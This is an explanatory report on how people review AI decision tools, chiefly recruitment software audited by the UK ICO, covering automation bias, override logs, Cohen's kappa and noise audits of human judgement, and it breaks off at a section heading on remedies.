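# Training and written procedures for people who review AI decisions

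## What reviewing an AI decision involves, and how consistency is measured

Organisations use scores, rankings and recommendations from AI systems to help make decisions about people, such as which job applicants to interview, which benefit claims to investigate and which scans a doctor should look at first. Many also have a reviewer, a person who checks the system's output and can accept, change or reject it. Regulators rely heavily on this check. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems to catch what technical safeguards miss.

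Review of an AI decision can be formal or informal. Formal review follows a written procedure that states what to check, how to record it, what action to take and who checks the reviewers. Informal review has no such document and usually no training, so each reviewer works by habit. *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), an audit report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, found that informal reviewers of hiring tools were typically untrained and checked unevenly. It is less clear whether a procedure and training make reviewers better at catching mistakes or only more consistent with one another.

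### One application, from the tool to the record

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative hiring system. An applicant records video answers to interview questions. One module transcribes the speech. Another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants and their answers, converts the responses into a fit score between 0 and 100 percent. A hiring manager receives the score but is free to ignore it when deciding whom to invite to an in-person interview.

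A known weakness of the system is that poor audio produces a poor transcript, especially when the applicant's first language is not English, and this can lower the score. Suppose a strong applicant with a cheap microphone scores 41. A manager who sees only the score has no reason to doubt it. In the version that Gaube and colleagues describe, the manager also has a warning tool that monitors audio quality and the word error rate, which is the share of words transcribed incorrectly. When the tool shows a warning, the manager can set the score aside, watch the video and judge the applicant independently.

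Different tools give reviewers different information. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager receives a red, amber or green rating for each candidate, along with the candidate's answers. In another example on the same page, the recruiter can also consult CVs. Answers that a manager doesn't open have no effect on the decision.

If the manager invites the applicant despite the 41, that is an override, meaning a reviewer's decision to change or reject the system's output. If the manager watches the whole video and concludes that 41 was about right, that is just as much a review, but it is not an override. An override log, which records each override and the reasons for it, would include the first case but not the second. Draft guidance in the ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* advises employers to record every override,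 because the record helps them evaluate both the system and its reviewers.

In the hiring example, the manager's report then goes to technicians, who monitor the system's overall performance and can switch off the evaluation module, and to compliance officers, who judge whether a reported problem amounts to unfair treatment. One bad microphone is a minor problem, but forty low scores among applicants with the same accent would be a pattern that a manager handling a few files a day is unlikely to spot. When Gaube and colleagues wrote out the example, they also found that two of the designated overseers could each leave a problem to the other.

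Under this fairly careful design, managers know what to look at and whom to tell, but they still rely on their training and "their own discretion" to decide whether to intervene. The example doesn't specify how bad a transcript has to be before a manager should disregard the score, so two managers could both follow the design and still treat the same applicant differently.

### Quality checks, involvement and intervention

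People may look at an application like this one at different moments and for different purposes, and it is easy to run these together.

In a quality check, someone looks for faults in the system by testing whether a selection of its outputs is fair and accurate. The selection can be random, or it can be risk-based, meaning that a warning sign such as an ambiguous input or an ungraded output triggers the review. The ICO suggests doing both. A random sample allows an estimate of how often the tool goes wrong overall. Risk-based review will probably find more mistakes per hour of work, but it gives no such estimate because it deliberately picks suspicious cases. If one output in fifty is sampled at random, the applicant with the bad microphone has a 2% chance of a check. A trigger for poor audio would catch the case every time, though possibly after the rejection had gone out.

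Human involvement means that a person takes part in a decision before it takes effect. Under UK law, a decision with meaningful human involvement does not count as solely automated. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), treats meaningful involvement as owed to each person in each decision. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unreviewed.

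Human intervention takes place after the decision, when the person affected asks for it. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the reviewer should consider both the data the system used and any new evidence the person supplies. New evidence can change the case entirely. For example, an applicant may explain that the microphone was broken, which the file may not show. Spot checks do not count as human intervention, because the person affected did not ask for them.

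A company that samples 5% of its outputs every month may have respectable quality control and still have nobody involved in the other 95% of decisions. An appeals desk does not solve this, because it handles only the decisions people complain about. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may stay silent because they do not know the procedure or fear that using it will count against them.

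### Automation bias

In each of these settings, the reviewer usually knows the machine's answer before forming a view. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such an answer too readily and discount evidence against it. It can cause errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. A manager who has already seen the 41 may watch the video looking for reasons the applicant deserved it.

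Expertise does not seem to stop people from relying too much on automated advice. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found this tendency in both novices and experts and concluded that training alone does not prevent the resulting errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Explanations may not help much. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, also cited in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

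Careless acceptance can have causes other than bias. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. A manager with 300 files to review in one afternoon may trust the tool no more than anyone else does, but the log will look the same as if bias were the cause.

### Agreement is not correctness

Consistency is the degree to which different reviewers, or one reviewer at different times, treat the same case alike. Accuracy is the degree to which their conclusions are correct. A group of reviewers can be highly consistent but have low accuracy.

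The ICO warns that screening software can eliminate candidates for a CV gap caused by serious illness. Suppose a tool rejects 50 applicants, five of whom are well qualified and have such a gap, which their cover letters explain. Two reviewers have both learned to treat a gap of more than a year as a sound reason for rejection. Neither opens the cover letters, and both uphold all five rejections. They also reach identical conclusions on the other 45 files. Their agreement is 100%, even though five people did not get a fair hearing. Writing the rule about gaps into a procedure would make matters worse, because every new reviewer would learn the same mistake.

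Consistency is still worth measuring. If a case has one right answer and two reviewers disagree on whether to accept the output, one of them must be wrong, so disagreement sets a minimum on the amount of error. Consistency is also much easier to measure than accuracy, because it requires only that two reviewers judge the same files, while accuracy requires knowing the right answer. In hiring, an employer may never learn whether a rejection was right, because the rejected applicant never does the job.

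### Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement between two reviewers, the obvious measure of consistency, can be badly misleading. Two reviewers who both say yes most of the time will agree often, even if neither examines the cases. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an example in which two observers agree on 68% of subjects even though their ratings are statistically unrelated.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

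kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The formula divides the agreement the reviewers achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at the level of chance gives 0, and agreement below that level gives a negative number.

Suppose two reviewers each see the same 200 outputs of a screening tool and decide independently whether to accept or reject each one.

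| | Reviewer B accepts | Reviewer B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A accepts** | 176 | 10 | 186 |
| **Reviewer A rejects** | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| **Total** | 186 | 14 | 200 |

They agree on 176 + 4 = 180 outputs, so observed agreement is 180/200, or 90%.

Each reviewer accepts 186 of 200 outputs (93%) and rejects 14 (7%). If their decisions were unrelated, both would accept 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8649 of the time and both would reject 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049 of the time. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.8698, or about 87%.

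Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698) = 0.0302 / 0.1302, or about 0.23.

That is a poor result. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) treats values above 0.6 as high agreement and values below 0.4 as discordance. Of the 24 outputs in the table that at least one reviewer rejected, both reviewers rejected only four. For the other 20 applicants, whether the tool's output stood depended on which reviewer opened the file.

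*Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* explains that kappa drops when one answer dominates, even if percentage agreement stays the same. This matters here because reviewers accept most outputs of most tools. If the two reviewers had both accepted 90 outputs, both rejected 90 and split on the same 20, observed agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80 instead of 0.23. That difference alone doesn't show that one pair was more careful than the other. Small counts also make kappa unstable. If just two of the 20 disputed outputs in the original table became joint rejections, one from each side of the split, kappa would rise from 0.23 to about 0.35. It therefore seems sensible to report the four counts alongside kappa, and to test reviewers on cases with a more even mix of acceptable and faulty outputs.

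### What an override rate can show

Many organisations will already have a simpler figure, the share of outputs that reviewers override. In the table above, each reviewer overrode 14 of 200 outputs, or 7%. The two reviewers overrode mostly different cases, but a manager comparing only their override rates would think them interchangeable.

A low rate is especially hard to read. It could mean that the tool rarely errs, or that reviewers rarely look. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person tries to pick out real problems without raising false alarms. Seen that way, an override rate mixes together how often the tool is wrong, how many of its errors reviewers catch, and how many correct outputs they spoil. Three invented teams, each reviewing 1,000 outputs, show how different the mixtures can be:

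| Team | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive reviewers, good tool | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% |
| Passive reviewers, poor tool | 100 | 20 | 0 | 2% |
| Haphazard reviewers, poor tool | 100 | 2 | 18 | 2% |

The passive team lets 80 errors through, while the haphazard team lets 98 through and adds 18 of its own. The 2% figure does not distinguish either team from the attentive one.

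High override rates are also ambiguous. The ICO says that frequent reversals after people challenge decisions may indicate a problem with the system. That is a reasonable warning sign, but the people who challenge decisions are not a random sample, so their success rate doesn't measure the tool's error rate. Reviewers may also be overriding good outputs out of prejudice or habit. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends reading the figures together with the reasons for rejection, the time reviewers spend and a qualitative review of cases.

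An organisation can test reviewers more directly by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real files. If the three teams kept to the same habits and each received 50 seeded errors, the attentive reviewers would reject all 50, the passive reviewers about ten, and the haphazard reviewers about one.

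## Recruitment tools in Britain: what two inquiries found

The ICO reported in November 2024 on the companies that build and supply hiring tools, and in March 2026 on employers that use them. Reviewers at the suppliers mostly checked whether a tool was grading people properly, while hiring managers at the employers decided whom to take forward, with the tool's score in front of them.

### The audits of tool providers

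Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO carried out voluntary audits of companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools. Some of the tools search databases for people who might suit a vacancy. Others score CVs and written applications, or assess candidates through games, psychometric tests and interview answers. The ICO left out tools that process biometric data, such as emotion detection in video interviews, and tools that use generative AI.

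The auditors read policies and procedures, interviewed privacy and technical staff, and examined design documents, system specifications and management information. At every company they covered ten areas, including human review, security, transparency and bias testing. They made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes across the ten areas. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and 3% in part, and rejected none. The ICO's description of its method does not include the number of companies audited.

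### Formal and informal review

Most providers had a person review outputs at some point, often by sampling them. Where this was a formal stage of the process, the ICO found that reviewers had been trained in what to look at, how to spot and log a problem, and how to respond to it. Where providers had not formalised review, staff typically had no training and "did not complete reviews consistently and thoroughly". The ICO recommended that these providers document the process and train their reviewers, so that reviews would be consistent.

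The ICO reports what staff in both groups had learned, but it reports how the reviews turned out only for the informal group. The recommendation suggests that the auditors thought formal reviews were more consistent, but the ICO doesn't say so outright, and it doesn't say that formal reviewers caught more errors.

The ICO also suggested that providers' review processes include both random and risk-based checks. It proposed that psychometric and cognitive behaviour specialists who work closely with the tool do the random sampling. An ambiguous input should trigger a risk-based check, as should a performance figure that points to possible bias. Many providers already had such a figure because they tested whether each group's selection rate was at least four fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If a tool selected 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio would be 0.7, below the 0.8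 threshold, and a reviewer would then look at the individual files behind it. Providers should also sample outputs whenever they change an algorithm, in case the change has introduced an error.

The ICO asks providers to record completed reviews, with the reasons, any action or change that followed, and any feedback to the development team. These records include reviews that did not change the output, which an override log would omit. A provider's policies should also state when a person may override the algorithm and how managers will sample and check the reviews.

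The ICO gives no size for the managers' sample, but a small one will usually reveal frequent carelessness and miss occasional lapses. For example, if a manager re-examines 20 files from a reviewer who handles one in ten badly, the chance of finding at least one bad file is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the reviewer handles one in fifty badly, the chance is only about 33%. It also seems wise for the manager to judge each file before seeing the reviewer's conclusion, since the manager may otherwise defer to the reviewer, much as a reviewer may defer to the tool.

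Some providers already did much of this. Their tools gave recruiters an indicative grade for each element of a written application. Staff checked a random sample of the grades and how the tool had weighted each element. They also monitored how many grades recruiters changed and looked for trends in those changes.

Another provider's tool learned from recruiters' corrections. The provider had not formally tested the tool's accuracy before launch and relied on it being "at least better than random". The ICO noted that the grades were only indicative and covered very limited areas, and that recruiting managers were trained to understand the grades' status. It would usually not accept the same standard for a tool that made decisions alone. Learning from corrections has a weakness that the ICO doesn't discuss. If recruiters mostly open applications with high grades, they will correct grades that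 are too high but leave most low grades unchanged, so the tool will get few corrections to grades that are too low.

### A provider that relied on recruiters to report bad matches

One provider did not review the quality of its AI search tool's results and relied on recruiters to flag suggested candidates who did not fit. The tool picked out people with relevant skills or experience for a vacancy from a large database of candidate profiles, which the provider had built from public job networking sites and data vendors.

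However, the provider had not made this clear to the recruiters or given them a way to send feedback or report errors. It also could not show the auditors that anyone reviewed the outputs in some other way. A recruiter who received ten names, three of them unsuitable, would presumably have ignored the three and contacted the other seven. The provider would have heard nothing, just as if all ten had been suitable.

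The ICO recommended both a feedback mechanism and proper reviews by the provider. Feedback alone would have helped the provider find unsuitable people in the search results, but not suitable people whom the search left out, because recruiters never see them. To find those omissions, the provider would need a different check, such as testing whether the search returns profiles that specialists have already judged suitable for a vacancy.

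Another case study in the audit report, on bias testing, appears to describe the same provider. The company had tested the search tool's accuracy but had not itself tested for bias. An outside organisation had tested for bias, but only on artificial datasets. If this is the same company, recruiters who did not know they were reviewers may have been the only people in a position to notice unfair results among real candidates.

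### How much weight the audit finding can bear

The finding on formal and informal review is credible as a description of what the auditors saw, because the ICO examined the same areas at each company and had access to internal documents that outsiders rarely see. But the ICO did not publish the number of providers that had formal review or any measure of agreement between reviewers. The meaning of "consistently" is also unclear. Reviewers may have reached different conclusions about the same output, or they may have checked some batches and skipped others.

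It is also impossible to separate the effect of a written procedure from the effect of training, because the ICO describes providers with both and providers that typically had neither. "Typically" suggests that a few informal reviewers did have training. Their results would be especially informative, but the ICO does not report them separately. Either training or the procedure might account for the whole difference. Other things could matter too, since a company that writes procedures probably also has more staff, gives them more time for each review and has managers who take an interest in errors.

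The ICO's method may have exaggerated the contrast. It lists interviews and documents among its methods, but doesn't mention watching reviewers at work or giving them test cases. Formal review produces records that an auditor can read, while a careful person who checks outputs without writing anything down leaves little evidence. But companies that agree to an audit may be more careful than those that don't. If so, informal review would be more common in the wider market than in the audits.

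The ICO's recommendation still seems sensible, since a written procedure and training are both fairly cheap and each could plausibly help. But a provider that could afford only one could not tell from the audits which to choose.

### The study of employers

The tools in the audits were supposed to support human recruiters, and the ICO warned employers not to let a fit score decide who was rejected. During 2025 it studied employers' use of automated recruitment tools. According to the ICO's *Introduction* to the study, it contacted 37 employers that seemed likely to be using them. It looked for such employers through web searches and customer stories on the websites of more than ten tool providers, then checked the employers' privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions. It held video meetings with 16 employers and corresponded with the other 21. The employers sent privacy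 notices, risk assessments and other records, and some demonstrated their tools.

Employers took part voluntarily, and *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO's summary of the study, describes the exercise as "not an audit or investigation". The ICO deliberately chose employers likely to use these tools, so its results can't be used to estimate proportions among all UK employers.

Most of the employers thought they were unlikely to be making solely automated decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 probably were. The disagreement was largely about what hiring managers did. According to the ICO, employers generally said they required managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and then select candidates by hand, so they saw the tool as an aid to a human decision. But they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many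 applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

### The manager who glanced at "red" candidates

The ICO illustrates this with a manager whose tool rates each candidate red, amber or green and provides the candidate's answers. The manager was told in training to review all the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections, which makes them solely automated decisions even though a person clicked the button.

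The ICO does not identify any employer in the study, and its *Key findings* presents the case studies as illustrations of practical challenges, so this one may combine several employers. The ICO says it frequently saw the broader pattern, in which low scorers got little attention.

Some numbers make the manager's habit easier to understand. In another of the ICO's examples, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Suppose that one manager handled them all, that the tool rated 1,000 green, 3,000 amber and 6,000 red, and that reading a set of answers takes six minutes and glancing at a rating takes six seconds. All these figures except the numbers of applications and roles are invented.

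| Rating | Applicants | What the manager does | Hours spent | Hours needed to read every file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Green** | 1,000 | Reads every file | 100 | 100 |
| **Amber** | 3,000 | Reads half, glances at half | 152.5 | 300 |
| **Red** | 6,000 | Glances at every rating | 10 | 600 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | | 262.5 | 1,000 |

At 37.5 hours a week, the manager's approach takes seven weeks, while reading every file would take almost 27 weeks. Four fifths of the time saved comes from the red group.

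The employer may lose very little by not searching the red files carefully, because it has ten green candidates for every role and a search might not noticeably improve the people it hires. But if the tool has wrongly rated 2% of the red group, 120 people lose their chance of a job because of an error that nobody looked for. The ICO found that the tension between efficiency and human involvement was most noticeable when employers were rejecting people, as one would expect if missed errors mainly harm applicants.

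An override log might not reveal the problem. If the manager overrides a tenth of the 2,500 files that get a proper reading, the log will contain 250 overrides with sensible reasons, and the overall override rate will be 2.5%. This looks like attentive reviewing. The employer would have to break the figure down by rating to discover that the manager overrode none of the red ratings, and even that could mean the tool was always right about those candidates. A record of whether the manager had opened their answers would show more quickly whether the manager had reviewed them.

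Comparing managers might not help either, because the unevenness is in how each manager treats different candidates. Two managers with the same habit would agree on all 6,000 red candidates. If two applicants give equally good answers but the tool marks one down because of a poor recording, a manager spends six seconds on that applicant and six minutes on the other. The applicant who most needs a person to check the tool's judgment is therefore the least likely to get a proper review.

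The legal position is also uneven, because within one hiring round a successful candidate may have had meaningful human involvement while a rejected one had none. By contrast, the ICO accepts that involvement is meaningful when a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, can also consult CVs, and then decides on each person.

### Why an instruction to review everything was not enough

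In the 2024 audits, the reviewers who checked unevenly were mostly untrained. The manager in the 2026 example had training and a stated rule, but still reviewed unevenly when there were many applications. If that example is representative, some of the inconsistency that the audits found among informal reviewers might have remained even if they had been trained.

The example is evidence against a brief instruction backed by training, but it doesn't test a full procedure, so it doesn't show that formal review fails under pressure. The rule was to review all the scores, and a manager who glances at a red rating has arguably done that. Nothing in the example suggests that the manager had to open the answers or write down a reason for each rejection, or that anyone would check a sample. The ICO had asked tool providers to put roughly these requirements in their procedures.

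Even with a full procedure and managers who understand their task well, 10,000 proper reviews would take 1,000 hours if each took six minutes. An employer could pay for those hours or find a legitimate way to reduce the number of files. Some employers in the study reduced the number by asking yes-or-no questions at the start, such as whether the applicant had the right to work in the UK. The ICO doesn't regard the result of such a question as a decision in the relevant legal sense, because the system applies a fixed rule without evaluating the person. But these questions remove only people the employer could not hire anyway, so they don't help it choose among thousands of eligible applicants.

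The remaining possibility is to acknowledge that the tool is making the decision. The ICO lets employers choose between arranging meaningful human involvement in each decision about each candidate and making solely automated decisions with the legal safeguards. Reading every file properly may well be impractical for an employer like the one in the table. That is a good reason to openly choose solely automated decisions rather than keep a manager in place to click through the red candidates.

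The second option depends on people being able to challenge a decision and have someone review it, and few employers in the study were ready for that. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* reports that two employers offered human review of a recruitment decision, and that both treated it as a general way to settle disputes. In one of the ICO's case studies, a chatbot interviews candidates and an AI system scores the interviews. The employer's emails tell candidates they have a right to human intervention, but the employer has no method for handling their requests. The search tool's provider, by contrast, relied on reports but gave people no channel for making them.

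Employers almost always told the ICO that candidates rarely queried or contested a rejection. The ICO says its evidence does not show why. Some candidates may well have been satisfied, but others may not have known there was anything to contest, since much of the privacy information the ICO read did not make clear whether a tool was making decisions or supporting them.

The weak review and the lack of safeguards both arose because employers believed their managers were making the decisions. These employers saw no reason to offer the safeguards for automated decisions. A candidate rated red could therefore be rejected without a real review and get no review afterwards.

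### What firms report about their own checking

If employers can be mistaken about their own review, surveys that ask them whether they check AI outputs need careful reading. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely impact, cites government research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. Not all of this AI use involves automated decisions about people.

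These figures show that most adopters believe they have some kind of check, but not how many outputs anyone examines or how well. An employer with the red, amber and green manager could honestly count itself among the 84%, and perhaps among the 67%.

The ICO reports a survey specific to hiring by Zinc, a company that sells background checks. Of the 1,000 UK human resources and talent professionals surveyed, 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so 2% and 37% can both be correct, but the gap suggests that a general figure for AI oversight is a poor guide to what happens to rejected job applicants.

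Official figures on automated decision-making have a related weakness, because firms classify themselves. Among UK businesses that handle digitised personal data, 1% reported using it in 2024, and 10% of large firms did. The impact assessment suggests that the overall figure is low because many systems retain some human involvement. That may be partly true, but a firm that wrongly counts a brief look as meaningful involvement will also report no automated decisions. The employer study gives some reason to think the true figure is higher.

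### Replies and follow-up

The tool providers raised little public objection to the 2024 audits. In feedback to the ICO, they gave the audits an average of 9.7 out of 10 for improving their understanding of the main privacy risks in their tools. The ICO later followed up with some companies that still had significant risks and confirmed that they had begun work on its recommendations. It has not said whether reviews became more consistent as a result.

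The employers in the 2026 study are anonymous, and their side appears mainly in the ICO's account. They believed that managers were making the decisions, and they reported faster hiring, better-performing candidates in the final stages and improved staff retention. In the ICO's accompanying news release, *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), Keith Rosser of the Better Hiring Institute welcomed the "employer-centred" report and said that AI could just as easily hinder as help the effort to make hiring faster, fairer and safer.

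The ICO wrote to the 16 employers it thought were making automated decisions, explaining why it thought so and recommending changes. All 16 agreed to act. The ICO's *Next steps* adds that each has a set date for improving its compliance, and the ICO has asked them for information showing what they have done. It also wrote to the other employers with general advice.

The ICO is still working on firmer rules. It consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions until May 29, 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version was due in the summer, and that a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions was not expected to take effect until 2027. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated November 13, still listed the guidance as forthcoming. There appears to be no public account yet of what the 16 employers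 have changed, or whether their managers now read low-scoring candidates' applications.

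## How far people disagree about the same case: an insurer and a hospital study

The ICO's audits did not show how much two reviewers of the same output might disagree. One way to find out is to have several people judge the same file separately and compare their answers. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues call this a noise audit, where noise means unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Their best-known audits took place in financial firms and did not involve AI. In November 2026, researchers reported a similar exercise in which people with clinical backgrounds judged the mistakes of medical AI systems.

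### The same file, priced by different people

*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial services firm. Both offices had the same guidelines but returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor.

To find out how common such gaps were, Kahneman and colleagues helped two unnamed financial organisations audit themselves. Managers wrote realistic case files. Professionals then spent about half a day putting a dollar amount on two to four cases each, as they would in their normal work. Everyone took part on the same day so that word would not spread, and the organisers did not tell them the study was about reliability.

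Kahneman and colleagues measured disagreement with a noise index, which is the difference between two people's figures as a percentage of the average of those figures. If one person says $600 and another says $1,000, the difference is $400, the average is $800 and the index is 50%. They calculated the index for every pair of employees and averaged the results. Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%.

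| | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | about 70 | about 50 |
| Cases | 6 | 4 |
| Noise index, lowest and highest case | 34% and 62% | 46% and 70% |
| Average noise index | 48% | 60% |
| Average among staff with five or more years on the job | 46% | 62% |

Kahneman's 2021 book with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, describes an insurer where the typical gap was 55% between two underwriters and 43% between two claims adjusters, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. When Kahneman and his coauthors asked 828 executives what gap they would expect, the typical answer was 10%. Kahneman gives the same 10% and 55% in an interview, Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*. The trade publication Insurance Thought Leadership's *our big problem noise* puts the number of underwriters at 48 and illustrates the gap with quotes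 of $9,500 and $16,700. With a 10% gap around the same midpoint, the quotes would be roughly $12,450 and $13,750.

The insurer may be one of the two firms in the 2016 article, since 48 underwriters would fit the smaller group. It is therefore safer not to count it as a third result. All the figures come from the people who ran the audits and are based on a handful of cases. Managers may have chosen files that were harder than average, and participants worked without the second opinion that a large quote might get in normal business. The exact percentages probably don't apply to other workplaces, but these weaknesses seem unlikely to explain gaps about five times as large as executives expected.

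Kahneman and colleagues attribute some of the variation to irrelevant influences such as mood, and some to how people learn these jobs. A chess player soon finds out whether a move was bad, but a loan officer waits years to see how a loan turns out and almost never learns what happened to a rejected applicant. Without quick feedback, experience makes people more confident but doesn't necessarily bring their judgments closer together, which fits the figures for long-serving staff. Professionals also tend to assume that competent colleagues would agree with them. Reviewers of AI outputs are often in the same position, because only one person reviews each case and nobody finds out what a colleague would have decided.

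### Bias, severity and individual patterns

Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an editorial that applies the book's ideas to radiation oncology, set out how bias and noise combine:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, so it captures mistakes that reviewers share. Noise is the spread of errors around that average. Because the equation squares both, being ten points too high is as bad as being ten points too low. Noise then divides further:

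noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise is a difference in overall severity, as when one reviewer is stricter with everybody. Pattern noise is a difference in how reviewers respond to particular cases. One reviewer may forgive a poor recording but mark down a short answer, while another does the reverse. Pattern noise includes occasion noise, which is variation in one person's judgments over time, caused by things like tiredness or time pressure.

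Suppose three reviewers each score three applicants out of 100, and that the right scores are somehow available. All the numbers are invented.

| | Right score | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Reviewers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Applicant 1** | 50 | 58 | 40 | 40 | 46 |
| **Applicant 2** | 60 | 62 | 62 | 44 | 56 |
| **Applicant 3** | 70 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| **Average** | 60 | 62 | 56 | 50 | 56 |

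The reviewers average 56 when they should average 60, so bias is −4 and bias squared is 16.

Level noise depends on how far each reviewer's average is from 56. The differences are +6, 0 and −6, and the average of their squares is (36 + 0 + 36) / 3 = 24.

Pattern noise is the disagreement that remains after allowing for each reviewer's severity. Reviewer A is generally 6 points more generous than the group, so A's expected score for Applicant 1 is 46 + 6 = 52. A gave 58, which is 6 points higher. Of all nine scores, six differ from the expected score by 6 points, up or down, and three match it. The average of the squared differences is 216 / 9 = 24.

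The total is 16 + 24 + 24 = 64, which is also what the nine errors give if one squares and averages them directly. (The sum is this simple because the reviewers' average error is 4 points for every applicant. If it varied, one would square the bias for each applicant and then average.)

With a pass mark of 55, Reviewer A passes Applicant 1, who should fail, and Reviewer C fails Applicant 2, who should pass. All three reviewers give Applicant 3 the same score, which is 4 points too low. An employer without the correct scores could still calculate both noise terms, but not the bias.

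A single round of scoring can't separate occasion noise from lasting habits. If Reviewer A scored Applicant 1 again a month later without recognising the file and gave 52, the extra 6 points were probably a passing effect. Such effects can be large. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study in which software developers' time estimates for the same task on two different days differed by 71% on average.

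The two parts of noise are equal in this example, but in practice pattern noise may be larger. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) analysed 239,521 ratings of biomedical papers by 12,649 experts. In a simple model, the experts' severity accounted for 26% of the variation in ratings and the papers for 18%. A more detailed model allowed each expert to weigh features of a paper differently, such as a new finding or a technical advance. In that model, severity accounted for 11.5% of the variation, individual weighting for 49.5%, and papers and journals together for 7%.

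When Ward and colleagues shuffled the features at random, the share attributed to individual weighting fell to 0.6%, so the model had found a real pattern. But the experts had chosen which papers to recommend, so most were good and differed little in quality. The experts also labelled the features themselves, so some of the apparent differences in weighting may come from how they labelled them. If the finding holds for reviewers of AI outputs, most of the disagreement would remain even if the strictest reviewers were told to be more lenient.

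### Ten annotators and 50 AI errors

In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems that made decisions about hospital patients step by step as new test results arrived. In a pilot, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds all judged the same 50 decisions, giving 500 ratings. The decisions came from cardiology admissions at a Chinese teaching hospital, and each was the first in its case that an AI judge had marked as faulty.

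The annotators saw the patient's profile, the final diagnosis on record and the evidence available when the AI made its decision. They said whether the decision contained a clinical error that needed correcting, then rated its validity and its potential harm separately. Both scales had written definitions. Moderate harm, for example, meant a credible potential for clinically significant harm, such as delayed treatment or avoidable deterioration.

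Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the chance-corrected idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two people.

| Question | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Does the decision contain an error? | 0.28 |
| Does it carry moderate or severe potential harm? | 0.16 |
| Is it clinically unacceptable? | 0.04 |

These kappas are very low. If half of the answers about harm were yes, a kappa of 0.16 would mean that two annotators agreed on 58% of decisions, compared with 50% by chance. However, kappa also falls when one answer dominates, which may have happened here because an automated judge had already flagged these decisions as faulty. If 90% of the answers about acceptability were the same, a kappa of 0.04 would mean about 83% agreement. We can't tell from the kappas alone which situation applied.

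The main study suggests that at least the disagreement about errors was real. Groups of three annotators, with senior physicians settling some cases, judged 150 decisions that the automated judge had picked out in the same way, and confirmed an error in only 84. Opinion on whether there was an error was therefore probably not lopsided. On a larger set of decisions, agreement within the groups, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure), was 0.63 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, 0.28 on validity and 0.23 on harm. The annotators could check a final diagnosis against the one on record, but they had no recorded answer for the risk of a decision along the way.

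Other clinicians have agreed more closely. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians who rated 50 items reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.47, a figure lowered by a skewed mix of answers. The two studies used different tasks, so the gap in agreement doesn't show that one group was more careful.

Chen and colleagues conclude that harm is a matter of clinical judgement, and that clinicians disagree about which omissions count, how long a delay is tolerable and where moderate harm becomes severe. A safety rate therefore depends on the standard used, and they argue that an audit should report whose standard that was. They would have senior physicians settle wide disagreements instead of averaging the differing judgements.

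These annotators had written definitions, which are one part of a review procedure, and still disagreed about whether anything was wrong. No comparison group worked without definitions, so agreement might have been even worse without them. Chen and colleagues do not describe the annotators practicing together on example cases beforehand, and that may be what was missing.

### Three remedies and the evidence for them

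Researchers propose several ways to reduce noise, and the reasoning behind them is generally stronger than the evidence.

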